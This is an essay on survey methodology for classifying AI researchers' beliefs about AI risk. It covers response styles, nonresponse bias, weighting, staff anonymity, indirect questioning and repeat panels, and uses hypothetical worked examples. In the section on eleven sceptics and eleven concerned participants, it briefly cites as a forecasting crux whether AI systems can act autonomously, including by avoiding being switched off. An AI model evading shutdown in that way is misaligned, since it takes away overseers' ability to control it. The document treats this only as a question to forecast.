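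If someone agrees with probability 0.8 and chooses the strong option with probability 0.3, the probability that they answer "strongly agree" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The probability is 0.56 for "agree", 0.14 for "disagree" and 0.06 for "strongly disagree". Another person with the same belief also agrees with probability 0.8, but if they choose the strong option with probability 0.6, their probability of answering "strongly agree" is 0.48.

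This separation can fail even when respondents have no response style. Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, simulated people whose answers depended only on their attitudes, then fitted a tree model that included a response style. The more lopsided the answers were, the more of the attitude the model counted as style. This happens because when nearly everyone agrees, the only variation left is between "agree" and "strongly agree", and the model counts it as style even if it reflects how convinced people are.

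Answers about AI risk often fall mostly on one side, as they did for Field's statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A simple tree model would treat much of the difference between mild and strong concern as response style, and might merge two real belief types. Merhof and colleagues found that letting the attitude also influence the second step counteracts this problem, though it makes the model more complex. Statements that divide respondents more evenly would also help.

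Tree models and models with shifting thresholds can both account for response styles. *Response Style Analysis with Threshold and Multi-Process IRT Models* (Böckenholt and Meiser, 2017) shows that the two approaches differ in how they represent a style and in how analysts choose between versions of a model. A belief type that appears under only one approach needs more evidence.

### Forced choice

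A survey can replace rating scales with forced choice, for example by asking respondents which of two risks worries them more. Respondents then have no statement to agree with and no end of a scale to favor. *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, by He, Bartram and colleagues, examines a personality questionnaire in this format, whose designers meant it to be less sensitive to response styles than rating scales. The study doesn't show whether forced choice would recover belief types.

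Forced choice also discards the overall level of worry, because a researcher who finds every risk alarming and one who finds them all trivial can rank the risks in the same order. Using it for Bao's eight consequences would remove the suspected response style from the ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent classes, but also any real difference between them. It would work better as a supplement to ratings, for example to find out whether people who rate every risk as likely still have a consistent order of priorities.

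## Who answers, and what is known about company staff

Most AI researchers invited to take a survey ignore the invitation, and remedies for response styles improve only the answers of those who take part. If worried researchers respond more often than others, the estimated class shares will be wrong however good the questions are. Company staff are even harder to reach, because most surveys recruit people through their published papers.

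The table below compares the main surveys, including the expert survey in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For that survey, Pew invited authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences if they lived in the United States.

| Survey | Who received an invitation | Fieldwork | Invited | Respondents | Response rate | Work in industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
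| Bao | corresponding authors of AI papers from 2010–2020 at US institutions | March–April 2022 | 29,655 | 2,352 | 8% | 16.5% |
| Grace and colleagues | authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | – |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | authors of AI preprints from 2020–2024 | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 7.6% | 23%, including government |
| Pew Research Center | authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, US only | August–October 2024 | 7,933 | 1,013 | about 13% | – |
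| Field | mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, plus PhD students, personal contacts and safety fellows | published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | 16.3% |
| Summit poll | people attending a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | – | 59 | – | – |

The surveys' response rates are calculated differently. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London report 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started their survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The 15% for the 2023 survey includes everyone who answered at least one question. Another 492 people opened that survey but answered nothing, and including them would raise the rate to about 18%.

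The surveys also invited different groups of people, a difference that response rates don't measure. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the 2023 survey left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. Pew included both, along with business events such as the AI Summit New York. If there is a belief type made up of people who worry mainly about present-day harms, it is probably more common in Pew's sample than in the 2023 one, even if everyone invited was equally willing to answer. The 59 people in the summit poll were selected in two ways, by attending the summit and by agreeing to let the organisers publish their answers.

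### The dispute over nonresponse

Mitchell ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it.

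Only Dietterich's refusal clearly supports the charge that the survey overstates concern, because he refused for a reason connected with his views. Mitchell's failure to respond matters if busy senior people think differently from junior ones, which she suspects. Van Erven's answers are in the data like anyone else's. Katja Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that some people decline because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they make up around 10% of nonrespondents, though she doubts the figure is that high. Even at 10%, the effect would be modest, because they would be only about 8.5% of everyone invited. If none of them would have given extinction from AI advances at least a 10% chance, and all the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 47% to 43%.

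The weak point in this calculation is its assumption about the other nonrespondents, which Grace defends with several arguments. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers paid respondents and sent many reminders, which gave people with no special interest in the subject a reason to answer. People who opened the survey could see just three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned human extinction.

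Grace's strongest argument concerns people who dropped out partway, who were 5% of those who answered anything. She reasons that even if these were the least concerned 5%, and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the second extinction question, the true median would be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%. The argument is weaker for the 2022 edition, which only 73% of respondents finished. The same worst-case reasoning can't put a useful limit on the effect of people who never started, because they make up 85% of those invited, enough to move the median almost anywhere.

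Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have motivated these people to take part, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the overall median, but weaker evidence about class shares, which can change while the median stays the same. About 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they make up less than 4% of the people invited. If 60% of them belong to a very alarmed class, compared with 10% of other researchers, that class makes up 15% of respondents but only 12% of those invited, so its estimated share would be more than a quarter too high.

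Bao used a different check, comparing people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after one, two or three reminders, on the assumption that late responders resemble people who never respond. The four groups did not differ significantly in age, gender, job title or attention to political and science news. They differed slightly in career length and research field; for example, the last group had more engineers than the first. Bao concludes that the sample has no overt self-selection bias.

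That conclusion is too strong, because Bao compared the groups' backgrounds and news habits but not their views of AI. In Bao's own regressions, background predicted those views poorly, so similar backgrounds are weak evidence of similar views. A better test, which the data would allow, is to estimate the class shares separately for each group. If the sceptical class shrank from, say, 25% of the first group to 15% of the last, it would probably be smaller still among people who never answered. Similar shares across the groups would be encouraging but not conclusive, since people who answer a third reminder may still differ from those who ignore it.

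An experiment that varies the invitation would be more informative. Pew Research Center ran one with 400 experts, offering half of them a $25 gift card, and adopted the payment for the full survey. In a hypothetical example, 10% of people respond without payment and 20% with it, and the worried class makes up 45% of the unpaid respondents and 38% of the paid ones. For every 100 people invited, payment brings in ten extra respondents, of whom about three are worried (7.6 minus 4.5). The worried share is therefore 45% among people who respond without payment and about 31% among those who respond only if paid, which suggests that it may be lower still among those who don't respond even when offered payment.

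A survey could randomise the wording of its invitation in the same way. Pew's first invitations produced very few responses, so Pew rewrote them to stress why the topic matters. AI Impacts had kept the topic vague. Stressing the topic's importance probably attracts people who already care about it, while a vague invitation may attract a more typical group. Sending each version to a random half of the list would show whether the class shares depend on the wording.

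### How uneven response changes the classes

Suppose 30% of researchers belong to a worried class and 12% of them respond to a survey, while 6% of everyone else responds. Of 1,000 people invited, 36 of the 300 worried researchers and 42 of the other 700 answer. The worried class then makes up 36 of 78 respondents, or 46%. The overall response rate is 7.8%, close to the rates that Bao and O'Donovan and colleagues report.

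If class $k$ has a true share $\pi_k$ and a response rate $\rho_k$, its share of the respondents is

$$\pi_k^{*} = \frac{\pi_k\,\rho_k}{\sum_h \pi_h\,\rho_h}$$

Only the ratio between the response rates matters. Rates of 60% and 30% would also turn 30% into 46%. A high overall response rate helps because it limits how large the ratio can be, while a rate of 7.8% sets almost no limit. If 80% of those invited had answered, the worried class could have made up at most 37.5% of respondents, even if every worried researcher had taken part.

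The answers themselves can't reveal the ratio, because a worried class that is large and one that is small but eager to respond produce the same data. An analyst can still show how much the conclusion depends on it. For a class with 46% of the respondents, the true share would be:

| How likely the worried class is to respond, compared with the rest | True share |
|---|---|
| half as likely | 63% |
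| equally likely | 46% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 36% |
| twice as likely | 30% |
| three times as likely | 22% |

A Bayesian analyst can put a prior on the ratio and carry that uncertainty into the estimate of the class share. If the prior gives a 95% chance that the ratio lies between one half and two, the interval for the share runs from about 30% to 63%, and a larger sample will barely narrow it. An ordinary interval for a sample of 2,000 would be only about four points wide, because it accounts for sampling error but not nonresponse.

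The same arithmetic applies to headline results. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If 55% of respondents held this view, and people who hold it were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, the figure among everyone invited would be 38%. The response rate and the invitation list therefore matter as much as the percentage.

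A survey with a low response rate could estimate each class's answer profile correctly but get its share of researchers badly wrong. If response depends only on class, the respondents from each class are a random sample of that class, so their answers have the same probabilities as those of members who didn't respond. A class in which 70% want to slow AI development will still show 70%, whether 12% or 6% of its members respond.

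The profiles will be wrong if people within a class respond at different rates depending on their views. In that same class, if members who want a slowdown respond at 12% and the others at 6%, the estimated figure rises from 70% to 82%. Selection of this kind can also break local independence. For example, half the members of a class might want a slowdown and half might expect human-level AI soon, with no relation between the two views. If members who hold at least one of these views respond at 12%, perhaps because the survey interests them, and members who hold neither respond at 4%, each view appears in 60% of the respondents from this class. Only 30% of those respondents hold both views, compared with the 36% expected if the views were still unrelated. A latent class model may add a false class to account for the difference.

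### Weighting the model

Survey researchers usually correct for uneven response by weighting. The biostatisticians Stephenson, Wu and Dominici built weights into a Bayesian latent class model for national diet surveys, which deliberately sample some groups more heavily than others. Each respondent's weight is proportional to the number of people in the population whom that respondent represents, and the weights add up to the size of the sample. The Gibbs sampler draws class memberships as usual. When it updates the shares and profiles, however, it adds up the members' weights instead of counting the members:

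$$n_k = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class } k} w_i$$

A person with a weight of 2 counts as two members of the class, and one with a weight of 0.5 counts as half a member. If the weights are right, the result describes the population and not just the sample.

Unequal weights also reduce precision. If 150 of 1,000 respondents are company staff, but the analyst wants to describe a population that is half company staff, each staff member gets a weight of 3.33 and everyone else gets 0.59. A standard formula for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives about 510, so the weighted survey is about as precise as an unweighted survey of 510 people. A sampler that only adds up the weights still computes its intervals as if there were 1,000 respondents, so they will be too narrow unless the analyst corrects them.

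In the example with 78 respondents, the right weights would count each worried respondent half as much as the others, but nobody knows in advance who is worried. Analysts have to base weights on recorded facts such as gender or country, which may not help. If 30% of men and 30% of women are worried, and worried people of both sexes are twice as likely to respond, then 46% of each sex in the sample will be worried, and weighting by gender cannot change that figure.

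Correcting the share of women in the 2023 survey would change an overall result by only about one percentage point if men and women differed as much as they did among the experts Pew Research Center surveyed. In Pew's survey, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Women responded to the 2023 survey at about 66% of the general rate, according to AI Impacts, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

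Country of education may matter more. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Those who did respond expected human-level AI earlier and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Grace points out to those who suspect an alarmist bias that weighting for this would make the profession look slightly more worried.

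Weights also need a reliable description of the population. Pew weights its survey of the US public to match known figures for education, party and other characteristics. This is essential because the cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who refused to join the panel or later left it, is 3%. Pew left its expert survey unweighted because no such figures exist for AI experts. Researchers who start from a list of papers, however, know what everyone on the list has published, so they can weight by topic. Topic weights should correct more of the bias than weights based on gender or age, because someone who writes about AI safety is more likely to be worried than someone who writes about image compression. They would not correct for the absence of people who don't publish.

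### Company staff in existing samples

Bao's sample included nearly 400 people in industry, but "industry" covers any firm that employs AI specialists, such as a bank or a carmaker. Probably far fewer worked for frontier AI companies. Bao's list was made up of corresponding authors of papers from 2010 to 2020, and 6,178 of the 35,833 email addresses no longer worked. People who left a university for a company after their last paper are likely to be among those Bao could not reach.

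Field's sample had about 18 industry professionals, but apparently only 14 rated the nine statements, since their average ratings are all multiples of one fourteenth. With so few people, each average is uncertain by more than 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale. Industry professionals agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the gap was only 0.3 points, so the survey doesn't show that people in industry worry less.

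Larger samples give some firmer results. In the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts, respondents from industry and academia both gave a median chance of at least 5% to extinction or a similar outcome. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government.

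The gap in confidence has several plausible explanations. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, people who distrust companies may avoid working for them, and some staff may be reluctant to criticise their own industry even in a confidential survey. Only the first two involve real differences in belief. A latent class model can't distinguish these explanations using these answers alone, but it could show whether company staff and academics who agree about timelines and loss of control still disagree about companies. If they do, the analyst should define the classes without the questions about companies and compare answers to those questions afterwards.

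### Letters, resignations and internal surveys

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

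The letter shows that concern about the pace of AI extends beyond a few dissidents, and its signatories are named, unlike respondents to an anonymous survey. It can't be used to estimate a class's share of employees, because nobody knows how many saw the letter and decided not to sign. If 10,000 employees saw it, the signatories are 12% of them, and if 50,000 did, they are 2%. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences, thought the request too weak or never received it.

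It is also hard to tell from signatures which beliefs go together, because everyone endorsed the same text. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so people who want to stop now and people who only want the option could both sign. Comments from some signatories suggest that the group is mixed. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic sees a US-supported effort as vital to the liberties of the free world. A short questionnaire sent to all the signatories could show whether they form one belief type or several, but it would still leave out everyone who didn't sign.

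Individual employees have gone further than the letter. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning about the rush towards self-improving superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, Coxon also said many colleagues in the industry privately fear such systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

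Nanda's statement is good evidence of one person's view, and it shows that at least some current staff will give a high figure under their own names. Coxon's claim about colleagues is much weaker evidence. People tend to talk about such fears with friends who share them, so an honest employee could easily overestimate how common the fears are.

Even an accurate statement that "many" employees are afraid wouldn't tell us what share of them belong to a given class. "Many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and reporters hear most from those who want to talk. The statement also wouldn't show what the fearful employees want done. If some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop, they might belong to two different classes, which a single question about worry couldn't separate.

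AI companies also question their own staff and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic, for example, has asked small groups of employees whether a new model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. These employees know the models well, so their answers are useful evidence about current capabilities, which bear on timelines, but much less useful as evidence of how staff see the long-term risk. The groups are also too small to rule out minority views. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds an opinion, as many as 17% of the staff could still hold it. And because the companies publish totals, an outside analyst can't see how each person answered the different questions, which is the information a latent class model needs.

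### Pressure, money and anonymity

Employees who doubt that a survey is confidential may give the answer their employer would prefer. Staff may feel awkward about calling the risks negligible if their chief executive publicly warns about AI, or about giving a high estimate if their company's leaders dismiss such warnings. If an analyst combines staff from both kinds of company, these pressures will create correlations between answers to all the sensitive questions, and the model may return a "worried" and an "unworried" class that partly reflect company culture. Checking how each employer's staff are spread across the classes would reveal this pattern, but not whether staff answered insincerely or chose employers they agreed with.

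O'Donovan and colleagues argue that people should be sceptical of risk assessments from those with a political or financial stake in a technology. Company staff often own shares in their employer. A slowdown could make those shares less valuable, while a belief that human-level AI is near could make them seem more valuable. Financial interest alone could produce a class that expects human-level AI soon and opposes slowing it down. Owning shares may affect both what staff believe and what they are willing to say, and greater privacy would help only with what they are willing to say. An analyst could compare staff who hold many shares with staff who hold few, but those with many will usually have joined earlier and may have different views for that reason.

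Removing names doesn't make a small survey anonymous. If 500 employees of one company give their team (one of ten), seniority (four levels), gender (male or female) and years of service (five bands), there are 400 possible combinations of answers. Even if each employee were equally likely to have any combination, about 29% would have one that nobody else shared, and a manager with access to the data could identify them. Asking only for team and seniority leaves 40 combinations, with about 12 people in each on average.

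The answers can identify people too. Nine statements with five options allow nearly two million different patterns, so a colleague who knows someone's views on a few of them might be able to find that person's row in the data. An independent organisation should therefore run the survey and keep the individual answers private. It can fit the latent class model and publish only each class's share and profile, leaving out any profile based on only a few people. This protects respondents, but other researchers can't check the model against the raw data.

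### Indirect questions

Randomised response protects people even from the organisation that runs the survey. In one version, each employee privately rolls a die before answering a yes-no question, such as whether the company should stop training larger models. Those who roll a 1 say yes, those who roll a 6 say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but the analyst knows how often the die forced an answer. If $\pi$ is the true share who would say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

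$$\lambda = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\pi + \tfrac{1}{6}$$

If 40% say yes, the true share is about 35%. With 300 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

The method works well with a latent class model, because the same formula converts each class's true "yes" probability into the probability of a recorded "yes". Respondents roll again for every question, so the forced answers don't create a relation between questions. However, each answer carries less information. If 90% of one class and 20% of another would truthfully say yes, the recorded figures are 77% and 30%. A recorded "yes" is then about 2.6 times as likely in the first class as in the second, instead of 4.5 times, so separating the classes equally well takes more questions or more respondents. The method also depends on respondents following the die, and a cautious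 employee may refuse to say yes even after rolling a 1.

A list experiment is easier to explain. Half the employees see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.25, the difference implies that about 35% agree with the sensitive statement. But this estimate is very imprecise. With 150 people per half and a standard deviation of 1 in each half's counts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 58%. The method also records only each person's total, not their answer to the sensitive statement, so it is poorly suited to sorting people into classes. It is best used to check whether direct questions understate how common a view is across the whole staff.

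Some surveys ask people what their colleagues think, on the theory that people will attribute their own unpopular opinions to others. Bao's dissertation compares scientists' answers about themselves with their answers about most AI scientists, though on a different subject, the use of social science in AI research. How likely scientists said they were to use it depended on their attitudes to social science and to working across disciplines. Their estimates for most AI scientists depended on other things, such as how risky and beneficial they thought AI was. Answers about colleagues therefore can't simply replace answers about oneself.

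A survey of company staff could test for candour by randomly assigning half of them to direct questions and half to randomised response. The two halves would then differ in their true beliefs only by chance. If 20% say directly that they want training to stop and the estimate from randomised response is 35%, the gap measures how much employees hold back when asked directly, provided that the randomised-response half followed the instructions. The analyst can then fit one model to both halves, with the same class shares but separate answer probabilities for the direct questions, to see whether all classes hold back equally or the most worried employees hold back most.

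## Repeat surveys and forecasts as tests of the types

Even after an analyst allows for question wording, response styles and uneven response rates, a class of worried researchers may exist only in one questionnaire. If the class reflects a real belief type, it should reappear among respondents whose answers weren't used to find it, and most of its members should still belong to it when surveyed again. Membership should also predict answers to questions outside the model better than job title or a single risk estimate does.

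### Held-out people and held-out questions

To check a class on new people, the analyst splits the respondents at random into two halves and fits models with one, two, three and more classes to one half. Holding each model's class shares and answer profiles fixed, the analyst then calculates how probable the other half's answers are under it. An extra class that only fitted chance patterns will make those answers less probable. It also helps to fit the model afresh to the second half and see whether similar profiles appear.

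Both halves of a split sample answer the same questionnaire, so a false class produced by the answer format will appear in both. Finding the class again in new people shows only that it was not a chance result of one sample. A false class can also persist over time, because response styles can last for years.

Predicting answers to other questions is harder. Suppose a survey finds three classes. The "alarmed" (20% of researchers) give high risk estimates, and 90% of them want AI development to slow down. The "eager and afraid" (another 20%) also give high estimates, but only 20% of them want a slowdown. The "unworried" (60%) give low estimates, and 20% of them want a slowdown. Suppose also that half of researchers work for companies, and that 30% of company researchers want a slowdown, compared with 38% of other researchers.

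The analyst leaves the slowdown question out of the model and then predicts each person's answer to it. The table shows the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| the overall figure of 34% for everyone | 0.224 |
| job title | 0.223 |
| high or low risk estimate | 0.195 |
| the three classes | 0.146 |

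Job title hardly helps predict answers to the held-out question. The risk estimate does better, but it groups the alarmed with those who are both eager and afraid. In practice, the classes would improve prediction less than this suggests, because nobody knows the memberships for certain. If researchers differed only by degree, a continuum model would predict at least as well as the classes, so the analyst should include one in the comparison. The held-out question should also have a different format from the others, such as a numerical forecast where the rest are agree-disagree statements, because otherwise response style could account for the predictions.

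### Latent transition models

A latent transition model extends the latent class model to people who answer the same questions more than once. It adds a table of probabilities $\phi_{kl}$, each of which is the chance that a member of class $k$ in one wave of the survey belongs to class $l$ in the next. For two waves, the probability of a person's answers is

$$P(y_{i1}, y_{i2}) = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} \pi_k\,\phi_{kl} \prod_j \theta_{kj}(y_{ij1}) \prod_j \theta_{lj}(y_{ij2})$$

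In an invented panel, 20% of researchers start out alarmed, 50% moderate and 30% unworried. Their chances of moving are:

| Class in wave 1 | Alarmed in wave 2 | Moderate in wave 2 | Unworried in wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Unworried | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The alarmed class makes up 23.5% of the panel in wave 2. This includes 16% who were already in the class, 6% who came from the moderate class and 1.5% who came from the unworried class. Two surveys of different people would show only that the class grew by 3.5 points, but the table also shows that 23% of the panel changed class and that most of these moves cancelled out.

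Assigning people to their most probable class in each wave and counting the switches would exaggerate how many people moved. With two classes and assignments that are right 90% of the time, 18% of people will appear to switch even if nobody changes their mind. The transition model avoids most of this error because it uses both waves to estimate each person's class in each wave. Suppose someone was clearly alarmed in wave 1, and their wave 2 answers are equally likely from an alarmed or a moderate person and impossible from an unworried one. Based on the table, the chance that this person is still alarmed is 0.80 / 0.95, or 84%.

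In the Bayesian version, the sampler draws each person's pair of classes together, counts the moves out of each class, adds the prior counts, and draws each row of the transition table from a Dirichlet distribution. The rows for small classes will be very uncertain because each is estimated from few people. In a panel of 264, a class with a 10% share has about 26 members.

### Why the profiles must stay fixed

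A transition table is meaningful only if each class has the same response profile in both waves. Suppose 90% of a short-timeline class and 20% of a long-timeline class say that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. If the short-timeline class makes up 30% of researchers, 41% of all researchers say yes. A year later, 55% do. If the profiles stayed fixed, the short-timeline class must have grown to 50%, which means a fifth of researchers changed class. But if the profiles can change, the long-timeline class's "yes" rate could have risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing class.

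More questions can help decide between these accounts. Suppose 80% of the short-timeline class and 30% of the long-timeline class expect people to lose control of advanced AI. If a fifth of researchers had moved from the long-timeline class to the short-timeline class, the overall figure for loss of control would rise from 45% to 55%. If only the answers about dates had drifted, it would stay at 45%. Questions that keep their meaning from one year to the next can serve as anchors. The analyst holds their profiles fixed and lets the date questions shift by the same amount for every class, as in the model for question versions. Nothing guarantees equal class shares across years, as random assignment did across question versions, so the result depends on choosing good anchors.

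Fast AI progress makes it hard to find good anchors, which are questions that keep the same meaning from one survey to the next. At the end of 2023, "before 2030" meant within six years, and at the end of 2026 it means within three. Someone who answered 2029 both times has kept the same date, while answering "six years away" both times moves the date from 2029 to 2032. Whether either person counts as having changed class depends on whether the analyst used calendar years or years from the survey date.

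Even a consistent forecaster changes some answers as time passes. Suppose a person in 2023 gave a 30% chance of human-level AI before 2030, with 10 of those percentage points for the years up to the end of 2026. If those years pass without it and the person learns nothing else, the chance falls to 20/90, or 22%. If the boundary between two answer bands is at 25%, the person moves to the lower band and appears to have become more sceptical. Statements about what AI can't do go out of date even faster, since one that divided researchers in 2023 may be false by 2026.

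### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing the data these tests need. The survey began in June 2025 and is to continue roughly every month for three years. In the first three waves, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and there are extra prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues know of only one other repeated sample of AI experts, the respondents to the 2016 survey of AI researchers who also answered later ones.

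In the launch results, differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant, so a class could predict forecasts better than job title does and still predict them poorly. Murphy and colleagues also attributed about 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Classes can explain only the disagreement, so even perfect types would leave about half of the variation unexplained.

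The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first, in which panellists assigned probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040 on a "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

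The 74% figure may not show strong persistence, because one level on this scale is the distance from credit cards to electricity. If people's expected levels had a standard deviation of 0.75, about 65% would land within one level of their first answer even if the two answers were unrelated. We can't tell how stable the panellists were without knowing the real spread.

The same data show how bands can exaggerate changes in opinion. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, although the average moved by only a fifth of a level. A model fitted to each person's most likely level might place many experts in a different class, when most of them had probably shifted only slightly across a boundary.

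The eighth wave provides only a baseline for timelines. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. Its definition requires a commercial system that beats all but the top tenth of professionals at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same probability and the year 2047.

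The year 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (the 80% chance that it arrives this century × 0.5), and would reach 50% in the late 2050s. An analyst should sort panellists by this combined probability for a fixed year. Otherwise the short-timeline class will include people who think AGI is unlikely but expect it soon if it comes at all.

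Being a superforecaster does not seem to correspond to a belief type either. In 2025 the superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts. By spring 2026 they had raised their expectations about twice as much as the experts had, and gave earlier dates for AGI. They also gave 2028 as the year when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts gave 2030.

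An analyst could use this panel to test the types properly by forming classes from the first three waves (leaving out the disputed question about three scenarios), checking them against the later waves and estimating a transition table. Murphy and colleagues plan a similar analysis, using standard clustering methods to look for "schools of thought" among the forecasts. But the 264 people are only about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who answered at least one of the first three waves, and if one class drops out faster than the others, the transition table will be wrong. Panellists also see the same background figures before they answer, which may make their forecasts more alike than their beliefs.

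The institute publishes summary tables and a tool for exploring the forecasts, but fitting a transition model requires each person's answers linked across waves. No such file appears to be public, so an outside analyst would have to ask for access.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In an earlier project, the institute tested whether long discussion would bring opposing camps closer to agreement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

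The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of that fall, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

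The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR would find that AI systems can operate autonomously, including by avoiding being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of their dispute was about what happens after 2030.

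The two groups differed by a factor of more than 100 on the question about 2100, but their answers about the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction in that period. A latent class model that included only the question about 2100 would miss this similarity and would probably describe the sceptics as people who think AI is safe, although several of them said that even a 1% risk was high.

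The project can't show whether belief types exist, because the organisers chose people for their disagreement. Picking 11 people from each end of a smooth continuum would also produce two distant groups, and people at the ends of a continuum can be as stubborn as members of a type. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while everyone in the concerned group was a specialist, so differences in belief can't be separated from differences in training. The project does give better evidence that beliefs persist than Field's reading experiment, since dozens of hours of argument are a much harder test than one essay. The institute published group results and anonymised quotations, but it appears not to have published individual forecasts.

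### Scored forecasts

Whether class membership predicts what people forecast is a better test of the belief types than whether their forecasts are accurate. Analysts can score forecasts once events have settled them, but the scores only show which type was right. They don't show whether the types exist, because members of a real class can still make wrong forecasts.

The research group Epoch AI scored the results of a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, comparing people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The short-timeline group tended to give higher forecasts for AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), so timelines did predict other answers, but the two groups were nearly equally accurate. On benchmarks related to AI research, the average accuracy score was −0.014 for short timelines and +0.059 for long ones,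 a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and higher is better.

Epoch AI also points out that long timelines can have different causes. Some people expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others, such as Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, think benchmarks are less informative about how close human-level AI is. These could be two belief types that would look the same if people gave only a date. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found a similar division among experts, who disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy and less about how fast AI would progress.

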